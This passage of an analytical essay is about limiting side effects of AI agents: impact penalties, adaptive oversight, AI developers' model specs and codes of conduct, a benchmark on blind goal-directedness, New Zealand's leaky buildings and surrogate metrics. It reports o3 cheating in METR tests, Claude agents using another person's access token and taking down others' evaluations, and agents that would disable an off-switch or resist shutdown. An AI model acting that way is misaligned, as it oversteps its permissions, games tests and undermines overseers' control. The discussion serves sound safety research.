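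In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. Each agent had only one auxiliary goal, which came from a small neural network trained on images from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward with AUP |
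|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty ought to make the task harder. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agents' learning. A simpler penalty on every changed cell prevented side effects better than AUP in some of the static tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents wandered and usually earned nothing.

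Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than those with one, even though more goals should have covered more kinds of damage. The researchers could not explain why. They ran the main comparison on levels the agents had trained on. In a separate experiment on entirely new levels, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised algorithm, but more than it did on familiar levels.

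These agents learned to play one game from scratch, while a modern language-model agent can work with almost any software. Even within SafeLife, the penalty removed anywhere from a quarter to most of the side effects. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

### Choosing a baseline

Any measure of change needs a baseline, and the simplest is the starting state. But this baseline penalises the agent for every later change, including those it did not cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents that used this baseline with relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten the dish.

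Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent avoids this, as long as doing nothing is safe. A driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash, yet Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a self-driving agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

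One fix is to use a safe default, such as staying in the lane, but somebody has to design one for each task. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. The procurement agent would have the same problem. If its backup contract expires unless someone renews it each month, the agent can do nothing, let the contract expire and receive no penalty.

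### Undoing the good just done

If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, success can count as a change. The vase test rewards an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase is whole. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues solved this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

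This also removes the agent's reason to clean up after itself. In an example that Lindner and colleagues take from later work by Krakovna and others, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind through the open door would knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, with future effects included, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty.

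That later work proposed letting the agent undo anything, while rewarding it for every moment the task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, that a reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh its side effects, and that an agent earning continuous rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest mapping which events cause which. The agent could then undo its preparations, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of achieving its goal. This would need an accurate causal map and, so far, a task with a definite end.

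### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss almost all of a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Its only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points, and doing nothing now but disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is 1, although permanent operation is worth about 250 points more than being shut down.

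Their solution is to have the agent simulate and compare two futures, one where it acts once and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues simulated up to nine steps, so damage on the tenth step would not have counted.

Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps but give each one less weight than the one before. Damage that first appears after k steps counts γᵏ times as much as the same damage would if it appeared immediately. If γ is 0.99, the damage keeps 37% of its weight after 100 steps but only 0.004% after 1,000. A γ closer to 1 would give late damage more weight, but the simulation would still need to predict that damage. If it doesn't predict that the procurement agent's cheap disks will fail in their third year, the agent can buy them without a penalty for the failure.

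Lindner and colleagues also object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its first action. In the simulation, for example, an agent that jumps can't prepare to land. They suggest simulating what the agent would do next, which would make the penalty depend on the agent's own plans.

### Setting the penalty's weight

If the weight is too low, the penalty doesn't prevent damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues got good results with a final weight of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

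A natural way to set the weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of safe weights may be so narrow that one reduction skips it. In the backup example, suppose switching off the servers is more disruptive than before, with a scaled penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.02. The agent now switches off the servers only if λ is between 2 and 3.6. If an engineer starts at 10, the agent does nothing, and if the engineer then tries 1, the agent deletes the backups.

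Reducing the penalty's weight in smaller steps helps, but the engineer still has to recognise damage when it occurs. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 in each test and kept the one with the best score, using a score that counted side effects. A company can't calculate such a score for effects it hasn't thought of.

### Penalties on wanted change

A general penalty also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. If one process releases 1 kilogram of poison and another releases 3 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the AI chooses the poison. Changing the penalty per kilogram doesn't help, because the process that releases poison still gets the lower penalty. The AI would also have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

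In reply, they suggest giving more weight to the effects people care about, for example by choosing auxiliary goals that depend on clean water. This brings back part of the original problem, because somebody has to think of clean water. They also suggest that the agent ask a person when the penalty is high, instead of weighing the penalty by itself. A manager could then approve the oxygen and refuse the poison, provided the agent describes both accurately.

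The conflict is sharpest when the task itself is to change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have little impact, but the two coordinates together let the laser hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI finds out that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein also recognise that several AIs might each have a low impact while their combined impact is large and harmful.

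### A weight that responds to observed harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They replace AUP's auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. At each step the agent gives every available action a a usefulness score, U(a), and each overseer i gives it a score qᵢ(a). One action, a₀, serves as a cautious baseline. The penalty is

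Δ(a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀) |,

and the system picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a). It then observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α).

The target α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.10 and η is 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the weight λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level on average when one step in ten causes a loss of 1.

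Adding up the updates over n steps shows why the average loss approaches the target:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηn).

Once λ is high enough, the system always picks the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. λ then stops rising, so the last term can't stay above zero as n grows. This result holds even if someone chooses the situations to make the agent fail, but it requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline.

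Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which covers 13 types of ethical violation, including deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were the overseers. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

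| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were fairly close to their targets, and the guarantee allows them to be somewhat high after only 100 steps. In the first game, the 15% target did not reduce the reward. In the second, the 10% target cut violations by nearly three quarters but reduced the reward by 24%.

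The games made harm unusually easy to measure. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every available action before the agent chose one, because the system needed those counts to find the baseline. Most companies learn about harm only after it has happened, if at all.

### Harm that nobody observes in time

The update uses the recorded loss, so if nobody notices a harm, the system records a loss of 0 and lowers λ as if the action had been safe. If the target is 10% and half of all harms go unnoticed, the recorded rate can settle at 10% while the true rate is 20%. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, that would be nearly as many violations as with no penalty.

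If nobody sees any harm, λ falls by 0.01 at every step. In that game, its highest value under the 10% target averaged 0.57, and from there it would reach zero in 57 steps. The basic rule has no floor, so λ would then become negative and reward the agent for departing from the baseline. A floor at zero would prevent the reward, but the agent would still face no penalty.

Late reports do less damage if the maximum delay is known. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss arrives within D steps, the delay adds at most D/(t + 1) to the guaranteed limit on average loss after step t. This addition shrinks to one percentage point after about 100 times the maximum delay, which is a little over three months if harms take up to a day to appear and a century if they take up to a year. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be much lower.

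Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable reports of harm are often scarce, and that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A 5% target allows an average of one full loss every 20 steps, and no single event can count as a loss of more than 1, however much it destroys.

A capable agent could also find harmful actions that the overseers can barely distinguish from the baseline. If such an action scores 2 points higher than the baseline for usefulness, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.1 in total, λ has to reach 20 to block it. If λ starts at zero and the target is 10%, reaching 20 takes more than 220 recorded harms.

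The method also reintroduces a list of harms, because the weight of the overseers' objections depends on how often the agent causes the kinds of harm somebody chose to record. The overseers can object to an effect nobody anticipated, but an agent that rarely lies or steals would face a low λ, and so only a small penalty for damage of any other kind.

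## Telling language models to mind their side effects

Researchers have tested impact penalties mainly in small games. Companies that deploy language-model agents usually handle unlisted effects instead by giving the model written instructions to avoid harm that nobody has specifically forbidden. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, and Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026.

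### An agreed scope

OpenAI (2025) gave agents detailed instructions in the October 2025 version of the Spec, which it has since replaced. It said that confirming every step would often be impractical, so the assistant and the user should first agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop to ask.

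In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and checks that it should pay through the user's saved travel account. OpenAI suggested storing such terms in a record that software could check and enforce. This trip's terms might fill the record's fields as follows.

| Field | Entry for the London trip | Kind of limit |
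|---|---|---|
| max_cost | $4,000 | Outcome |
| latest_time | 24 hours from now | Outcome |
| allowed_tools | Flight, hotel and transfer bookings | Action |
| tool_constraints | Pay only through the saved travel account | Action |
| additional_details | Hotel near Canary Wharf, non-stop flights if possible | Either, depending on what the user writes |

The assistant must stay within the scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider one. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get used to approving everything. Anthropic's figures on its coding agent show that users rejected plans far more often than single prompts, which supports agreeing on the scope at the start.

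Any sub-agents must work under the same scope, but the Spec didn't state whether they share one budget. If the assistant assigns the flights, the hotel and the transfers to three sub-agents and each treats $4,000 as its own maximum, they could spend $12,000 in total. Ye and Tan's rule would prevent this by deducting each sub-agent's budget from the parent's.

### Side effects and resources

Within the scope, OpenAI told the assistant to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. The examples are mostly actions, such as buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and expanding permissions, but the purpose is to avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have intended. The assistant should prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user or anyone else. It should also favour steps it can reverse by itself, and make a backup or do a trial run before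 any step it can't. For instance, when a user asks it to clean up an inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

An instruction to minimise side effects sets no threshold, and nobody is assigned to measure them. The travel company can confirm from its records that the assistant spent $4,100, but no record can show that it disrupted other people more than it needed to, so two careful people could disagree about whether it followed the instruction.

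The Spec has a similar difficulty with resources. OpenAI prohibited its models from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. Counting servers can't enforce this rule because it depends on motive, and 20 servers held for a task look the same as 20 held for their own sake. A separate rule against acquiring resources without explicit authorisation is easier to check, particularly if the authorisation specifies an amount.

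### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

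In the 2025 version, the rule on side effects was a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users could override. It is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already authorise.

It makes sense to let users waive the rule, since an engineer with a disposable test machine doesn't want an agent that backs up every file before deleting it. But the side effects may fall on someone else. If the operator of the DN42 agent had told it not to worry about side effects, the volunteers whose small servers it planned to scan would have had no say. OpenAI's root-level rules against serious harms would still apply, but they may not cover an irritating amount of network traffic.

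Another instruction that remains at root level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could delete real data. The rule also matters for measurement, because testers learn little about an agent that behaves differently whenever it suspects a test.

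Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This would bar the procurement agent from paying a contractor to run six extra servers that the cloud provider's count leaves out, but it wouldn't help the company detect the arrangement.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new version of the Model Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first when a payee's bank details have changed. A spending cap wouldn't catch a fraudulent change of details, since the amount is the same as usual. This is an easy case, however, and Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult ones. A harder version might involve an electricity company that has changed its details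 twice for legitimate reasons, a user who can't be reached, and a disconnection due the next morning.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. But the constitution, published in January 2026, also contains some specific guidance on agents. It tells Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, and to take special care before doing anything destructive. The words "would prohibit" extend the rule to harms nobody has listed, but they also make it depend on the model's prediction of what a person would say. The procurement agent would have to predict that its manager would forbid it to cancel the backup contract. If it predicted wrongly, the rule would not protect the contract.

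Microsoft's draft code of conduct focuses more on who is in charge. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that it bans certain actions and that Microsoft has asked for feedback. THE Journal (September 2026), in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

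These are mostly rules about actions, but the last one would affect outcomes too. In the factory example, a $700 cap and a quota of 100 units left the agent no way to finish the job without polluting the river. If a rule protected the river, an agent that followed Microsoft's draft would make 70 clean units and report that it had failed. If no rule covered the river, the agent could use the dirty process without working around anything, so the instruction to fail wouldn't apply. Nobody can say how well the draft works, because Microsoft hasn't yet used it in training. The company plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

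### Why judgement might succeed where formulas fail

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This addresses a weakness of the alternatives. A counter measures only the variable somebody chose. An impact penalty covers far more, but it doesn't separate the changes that matter to people from those that don't. The penalty on waste in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant favoured poison over oxygen, but a language model has learned from its training that poison kills people and that they breathe oxygen.

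The same advantage applies to the procurement agent's backup contract. If a language model has learned why companies keep backups, it can flag the cancellation as a problem before a disk fails, without auxiliary goals, a baseline or a penalty weight.

Even with good judgement, an agent can't choose options that its other limits have removed. The factory agent can't meet its quota within the $700 cap without polluting a river, however well it understands rivers. The best it can do is ask someone to relax the cap or the quota.

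A model also has to avoid the harms it recognises. If it notices 95% of harms but refrains in only 80% of those cases, it avoids 76% of all harms. How often it refrains depends on training, which may reward finishing tasks more reliably than it rewards leaving other things alone. OpenAI's o3 cheated in METR's tests although it could tell, when asked, that its plan went against the user's intention, so better knowledge of what people want would not have helped.

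### Blind goal-directedness

The best-known test of this problem is *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani et al., 2025), which studied computer-use agents. These agents operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The paper defines "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or appropriate in context.

The team wrote 90 tasks for a simulated desktop. In some, the request looks harmless until the agent considers the context. Others are ambiguous, so the agent has to make assumptions or ask. The rest have contradictory or impossible goals. Another language model judged each run, and its verdicts matched human annotators' 93.75% of the time.

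Nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, showed blind goal-directedness in an average of 80.8% of the tasks. Adding instructions to the prompt lowered the rate, but the problem remained substantial. Some agents focused on how to carry out the request and never considered whether they should. Others reached one conclusion in their reasoning and then did something else, or justified a questionable action by saying the user had asked for it.

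The 80.8% doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the team designed every task to provoke the behaviour. Some of the failures also harm no one. An agent that keeps trying to do something impossible may only waste time. The tested models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better. The finding that an agent's actions can differ from its reasoning is harder to dismiss, because written instructions work by influencing the reasoning.

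Reports from developers describe similar behaviour outside such tests. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an agent that needed to use GitHub but wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found and used an access token that it had identified as another person's. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that took down other users' evaluations is a similar case. In both cases, the model did more than the person had requested in order to complete an ordinary task. These are individual incidents, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

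### Whether newer models follow the instructions better

OpenAI has published some evidence of progress. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec.

| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
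| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The GPT-5 models scored much higher than GPT-4o, though part of the gap may reflect changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. The trend after GPT-5 is unclear. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking, a difference of about 12 conversations, which could easily be chance.

The published test contains only text, so it doesn't cover side effects in use. One conversation checks whether a model told to reply in a single haiku does so when the user asks for three. Guo and Wolfe explain that OpenAI uses other, internal tests for behaviour in agentic settings. They also describe the published prompts as simple, everyday situations without deliberate tricks. A model could comply with nearly all of them and still delete the wrong files. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2026 Spec, as quoted by KIberblick, that its deployed models "do not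 yet fully reflect" the document.

### Harm that the grader doesn't recognise

A bank can measure an agent's spending without understanding what the agent was trying to do, but measuring side effects requires a grader who can recognise them, usually a person or another language model.

Guo and Wolfe used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. It read the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric that identified the main point of the test, then gave a score from 1 to 7. It scored each response five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-5 Thinking also got the highest score of the models tested. That doesn't prove that it favoured its own responses, and people had checked the rubrics against their own verdicts on sample responses. But taking the median of five scores reduces only random variation, so it won't reveal a problem that the grader misses every time.

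Each rubric describes what its author expected to go wrong, so a response may pass if it handles that problem well but causes another that the rubric doesn't list.

Agreement between a model and human annotators doesn't settle this either, because both can miss the same harm. If 20 of 100 runs cause harm and the annotators and the model both overlook the same five of them, the agreement rate will still be high, but the study will report a harm rate of 15% instead of 20%.

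An agent and a grader are more likely to make the same mistakes if they are similar models. If an agent fails to recognise the harm in 10% of its tasks, and an unrelated grader misses a tenth of those cases, 1% of the tasks contain harm that nobody counts. A grader that is a copy of the agent may miss almost all of those cases and give the agent a nearly perfect score. A rising score could mean that newer agents do less harm, or that their harm is harder for the grader to recognise.

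Testers can reduce the problem by recording the whole state of a simulated computer before and after each run. Software would list every file, message, payment and setting the agent changed, and a person would examine the changes the task didn't require. SafeLife's side-effect score works roughly like this. The method finds changes nobody anticipated, but someone still has to recognise which ones are harmful, and ordinary software changes many files that don't matter. It also misses effects outside the simulation, such as what someone does after reading an email the agent sent.

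### Combining judgement with hard limits

Supporters of written instructions can accept all of this and reply that judgement need not be the only safeguard. OpenAI described the Spec as one part of a broader safety strategy. The headings in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which covers the company's always-on agents, refer to a model built to understand what the user means, along with rules that the user sets and a separate check before an agent acts.

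Combining judgement with hard limits makes sense because they tend to fail in different situations. Good judgement about which workloads were unused could not have prevented the deletion incident at Anthropic, because the faulty command no longer matched the agent's list. An hourly cap would have limited the damage. But the cap counts a long training run as a single deletion, while a model that looked at the job's start time could see that it was worth asking the owner first.

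Prompt injection is another reason to keep the hard limits. It affects an agent's judgement as well as its actions, so the agent can't reliably protect itself by thinking harder. Checks run by ordinary code, like those in AP2, don't depend on the agent's judgement.

Some harms can pass both controls. A language model learns what is dangerous mostly from what people have written. If the procurement agent stays within budget but buys disks with an undiscovered defect, the model has no reason to object. The agent, the manager who approves the order and the grader who later reviews it would all consider the purchase sensible until the disks began to fail.

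## Harm that appears years later: New Zealand's leaky buildings

Disks with a hidden defect look sound on the day the procurement agent buys them, and New Zealand had the same problem with houses. Between 1992 and 2005, builders built tens of thousands of homes that satisfied local officials and then rotted inside their walls. The country had just adopted performance-based regulation, in which the law sets the result a builder must achieve and lets the builder choose the method, much as an outcome-level limit does for an AI agent. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that many people regard the episode as a textbook example of how not to regulate this way.

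### A law about results

The Building Act 1991 and the code under it replaced rules that prescribed how to build. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in the industry, and that the new code came into force on 1 January 1993.

The code's main rule on rain was one sentence, which required roofs and outer walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness, or damage" to parts of the building. A separate durability clause required a wall's structural frame to last at least 50 years and most cladding to last at least 15.

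A builder could comply by copying an Acceptable Solution, a published design that officials were required to approve. Anyone who wanted to build differently could propose an Alternative Solution. The local council or a private certifier then had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would perform.

### How the walls rotted

In February 2002 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, set up an inquiry under Don Hunn. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) gives the fullest early account of the problem. It describes a fashion for "Mediterranean" houses with flat plaster walls, balconies and little or no roof overhang. Builders made these walls from monolithic cladding, which is panels with a continuous coating and sealed joints. About 41% of new homes had this cladding.

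The panels were rigid, but the timber frame behind them moved as it dried and shifted in the wind, so the seals failed. Rain came in through the joints and around windows and balcony rails. Many builders had left out the flashings, the strips that carry water away from these gaps. The water could not easily drain or dry, and soaked the frame, which was often untreated timber. Hunn and colleagues saw houses in which much of the frame had rotted within two years of construction.

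Older houses also leaked, but their builders expected some water to get past the cladding and gave it a way out. The new code did not spell out this safeguard, and some builders dropped it when they changed methods. Builders told the inquiry that putting it back would add little to the cost of a house.

### Why the walls passed

An official can't tell from a new, dry wall whether it will still be dry in ten years, so the decision has to rest on a proxy. The official guidance on verifying the cladding of houses was nine lines long, and most of those lines referred to a single laboratory test. In practice, officials relied on product appraisals, mainly from the research organisation BRANZ, which had appraised about 26 cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific testing for whether rain got through the wall. Critics told them that the appraisals relied heavily on the manufacturers'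 sales literature and covered single products instead of complete walls.

Nobody had to inspect a wall before cladding covered it. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how fast. Officials also put more effort into checking structural strength, for which they had detailed criteria, than into checking for leaks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers and test scores predicts this shift of effort towards whatever is easier to measure.

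Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code by saying that no leaky building complied with it. That is true in the sense that a wall that lets in damaging water has broken the rule. But nobody could show that a wall broke the rule until the damage had happened. The rule gave an owner grounds to sue years later, but the official who had to approve the wall needed some other test.

### Slow discovery and rising estimates

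Part of the delay was an effect lag, because seals take time to fail and timber to rot. The rest was a reporting lag, since a wall could be wet for years before anyone opened it. Owners worried about the value of their homes, and builders about liability. Many lawsuits ended in confidential settlements, which kept the evidence from other owners and the regulator. The government also heard late. Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* reports that the regulator's chairman apologised for not telling the responsible minister until 30 April 2002, more than two months after the inquiry had begun.

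There had been warnings abroad. Vancouver stopped most construction with one kind of monolithic cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina introduced restrictions two months later. New Zealand approved an average of about 22,500 homes a year from 1997 to 2001, and an estimated 9,200 of them each year had monolithic cladding. At that rate, builders added about 61,000 homes at risk of leaking between Vancouver's decision and the Hunn report, though many of them may have stayed dry.

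Estimates of the damage grew much larger over time. Hunn and colleagues assumed that half of the apartments with monolithic cladding would need repairs. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the damage for all homes, a figure that Zuccollo and Hensen cite, and others later gave higher estimates. Amounts are in New Zealand dollars.

| Estimate | Homes affected | Cost per home | Total |
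|---|---|---|---|
| Hunn inquiry, 2002 | 6,000 to 12,000 apartments | $20,000 | $120 million to $240 million |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2009 | 42,000, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000 | About $269,000 | $11.3 billion |
| Highest estimate by 2010 | 110,000 | $300,000 | $33 billion |

The 2009 total is at least 47 times the inquiry's. The wider coverage explains some of the difference, but the cost per home also rose more than thirteenfold. In 2002 some people in the industry thought even $120 million was too high.

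### What the inquiry blamed

Hunn and colleagues blamed no single group. They described pressure to cut costs, declining skills, vague official documents, weak appraisals and sites with more than 50 subcontractors, where nobody took responsibility for how the parts fitted together. These problems all involved a lack of accountability. They also criticised light-handed government and argued that the regulator "needs teeth", according to extracts from the inquiry's final section published by Laxon.

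They did not find enough evidence to blame performance-based regulation itself, which almost everyone in the industry still supported. Even so, they asked for more prescriptive Acceptable Solutions and test methods. In 2004 the government replaced the whole regime with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the case, calls "still performance-based but more conservative". The law still set the required results, but the supporting documents became more detailed, specifying treated framing timber in most walls and, on riskier designs, a drained cavity behind the cladding.

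Keeping the old rules might not have prevented New Zealand's leaks, since British Columbia and North Carolina had similar failures under mainly prescriptive codes. In Vancouver, more than half of about 800 apartment complexes built between 1980 and 1995 leaked. Tighter rules haven't ended the problem in New Zealand either, since BRANZ (2020) cites several studies that found leaks in homes less than ten years old. Prescribed methods can also keep out better ones. Designers told the Hunn inquiry that unfamiliar designs were hard to get approved, so they used the published solutions even when something else would have been more cost-effective. The inquiry thought cladding was an exception, because officials had approved new cladding too easily.

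The Hunn report does observe, in favour of familiar methods, that large housing companies that repeated tried and tested designs generally did not have leaks. Decades of exposure to rain provide evidence about a design that inspecting a new wall cannot. That evidence no longer applies if the builder keeps the design but changes the timber.

### Predicting late results from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more exact statistical method for using past records, which combines several early results into a prediction of a late one. The method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received a treatment, such as job training, and what happened to them soon afterwards. The other is older records that show early and late results for similar people, but not who was treated.

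Let S stand for the early results, Y for the late result and X for background facts such as age. The older records give the surrogate index,

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ],

which is the average late result among people with early results s and background x. The estimated long-term effect of the treatment is then

E[ μ(S₁, X) − μ(S₀, X) ],

where S₁ is a person's early results with the treatment and S₀ the same person's early results without it. If assignment was random, the difference between the two groups' average index gives this estimate.

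Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of data from four places. They left out the long-term results for Riverside and the record of who had received training in the other three places. Using the first six quarters of results as S, they produced an estimate close to the programme's true effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the actual long-term data.

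Besides a fair experiment, the method needs two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that once the early results are known, knowing whether somebody was treated doesn't help predict the late result. The second, comparability, is that the link between early and late results is the same in the older records as in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as requiring this link to stay constant, between treated and untreated groups and between past and new experiments.

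### Why a new kind of action breaks the prediction

Suppose a regulator's records of houses framed in treated timber show that each extra percentage point of moisture in the frame after one year goes with $2,000 more in repairs over 15 years. A builder tries a new wall that reads three points wetter than the old one, so the index predicts $6,000 of extra repairs. But the new wall also has untreated timber, which rots much faster at the same moisture level, and the extra repairs actually cost $40,000. Surrogacy fails even though the moisture meter is accurate, because the untreated timber adds to repairs in a way the meter doesn't measure.

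*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that treatments commonly bypass the early measurements in this way. Detecting the problem directly requires data on both the treatment and the late result for the same cases, and a new treatment has no late results yet.

Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy the product, so clicks are a useful early measure. Clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would overrate it. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Recording the type of timber would help the regulator in the same way, provided somebody suspects that timber matters.

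They also propose a library of indices that have matched real long-term results in several studies. The library would show which early measures have a good record for, say, job training. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) cautions that a perfect prediction in one study doesn't mean the index will work in the next, and suggests measuring how prediction errors vary across many trials.

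For small changes to familiar products, early results are often good enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point the same way. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months is short compared with the life of a house, though, and there are exceptions even online. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned that simple early measures can work badly for new products and radical changes.

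Sigerson and colleagues suggest that companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot's language model or its standing instructions. The problem is likely to be harder with AI agents that choose their own methods. People designed the changes in the Netflix experiments, and most resembled earlier ones. An outcome-level limit leaves an agent free to find a method nobody has tried, and the records used to support an early measure may contain no evidence about that method. If the company also rewards the agent for the early measure, the agent has a reason to look for methods that work like clickbait.

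### Making somebody pay later

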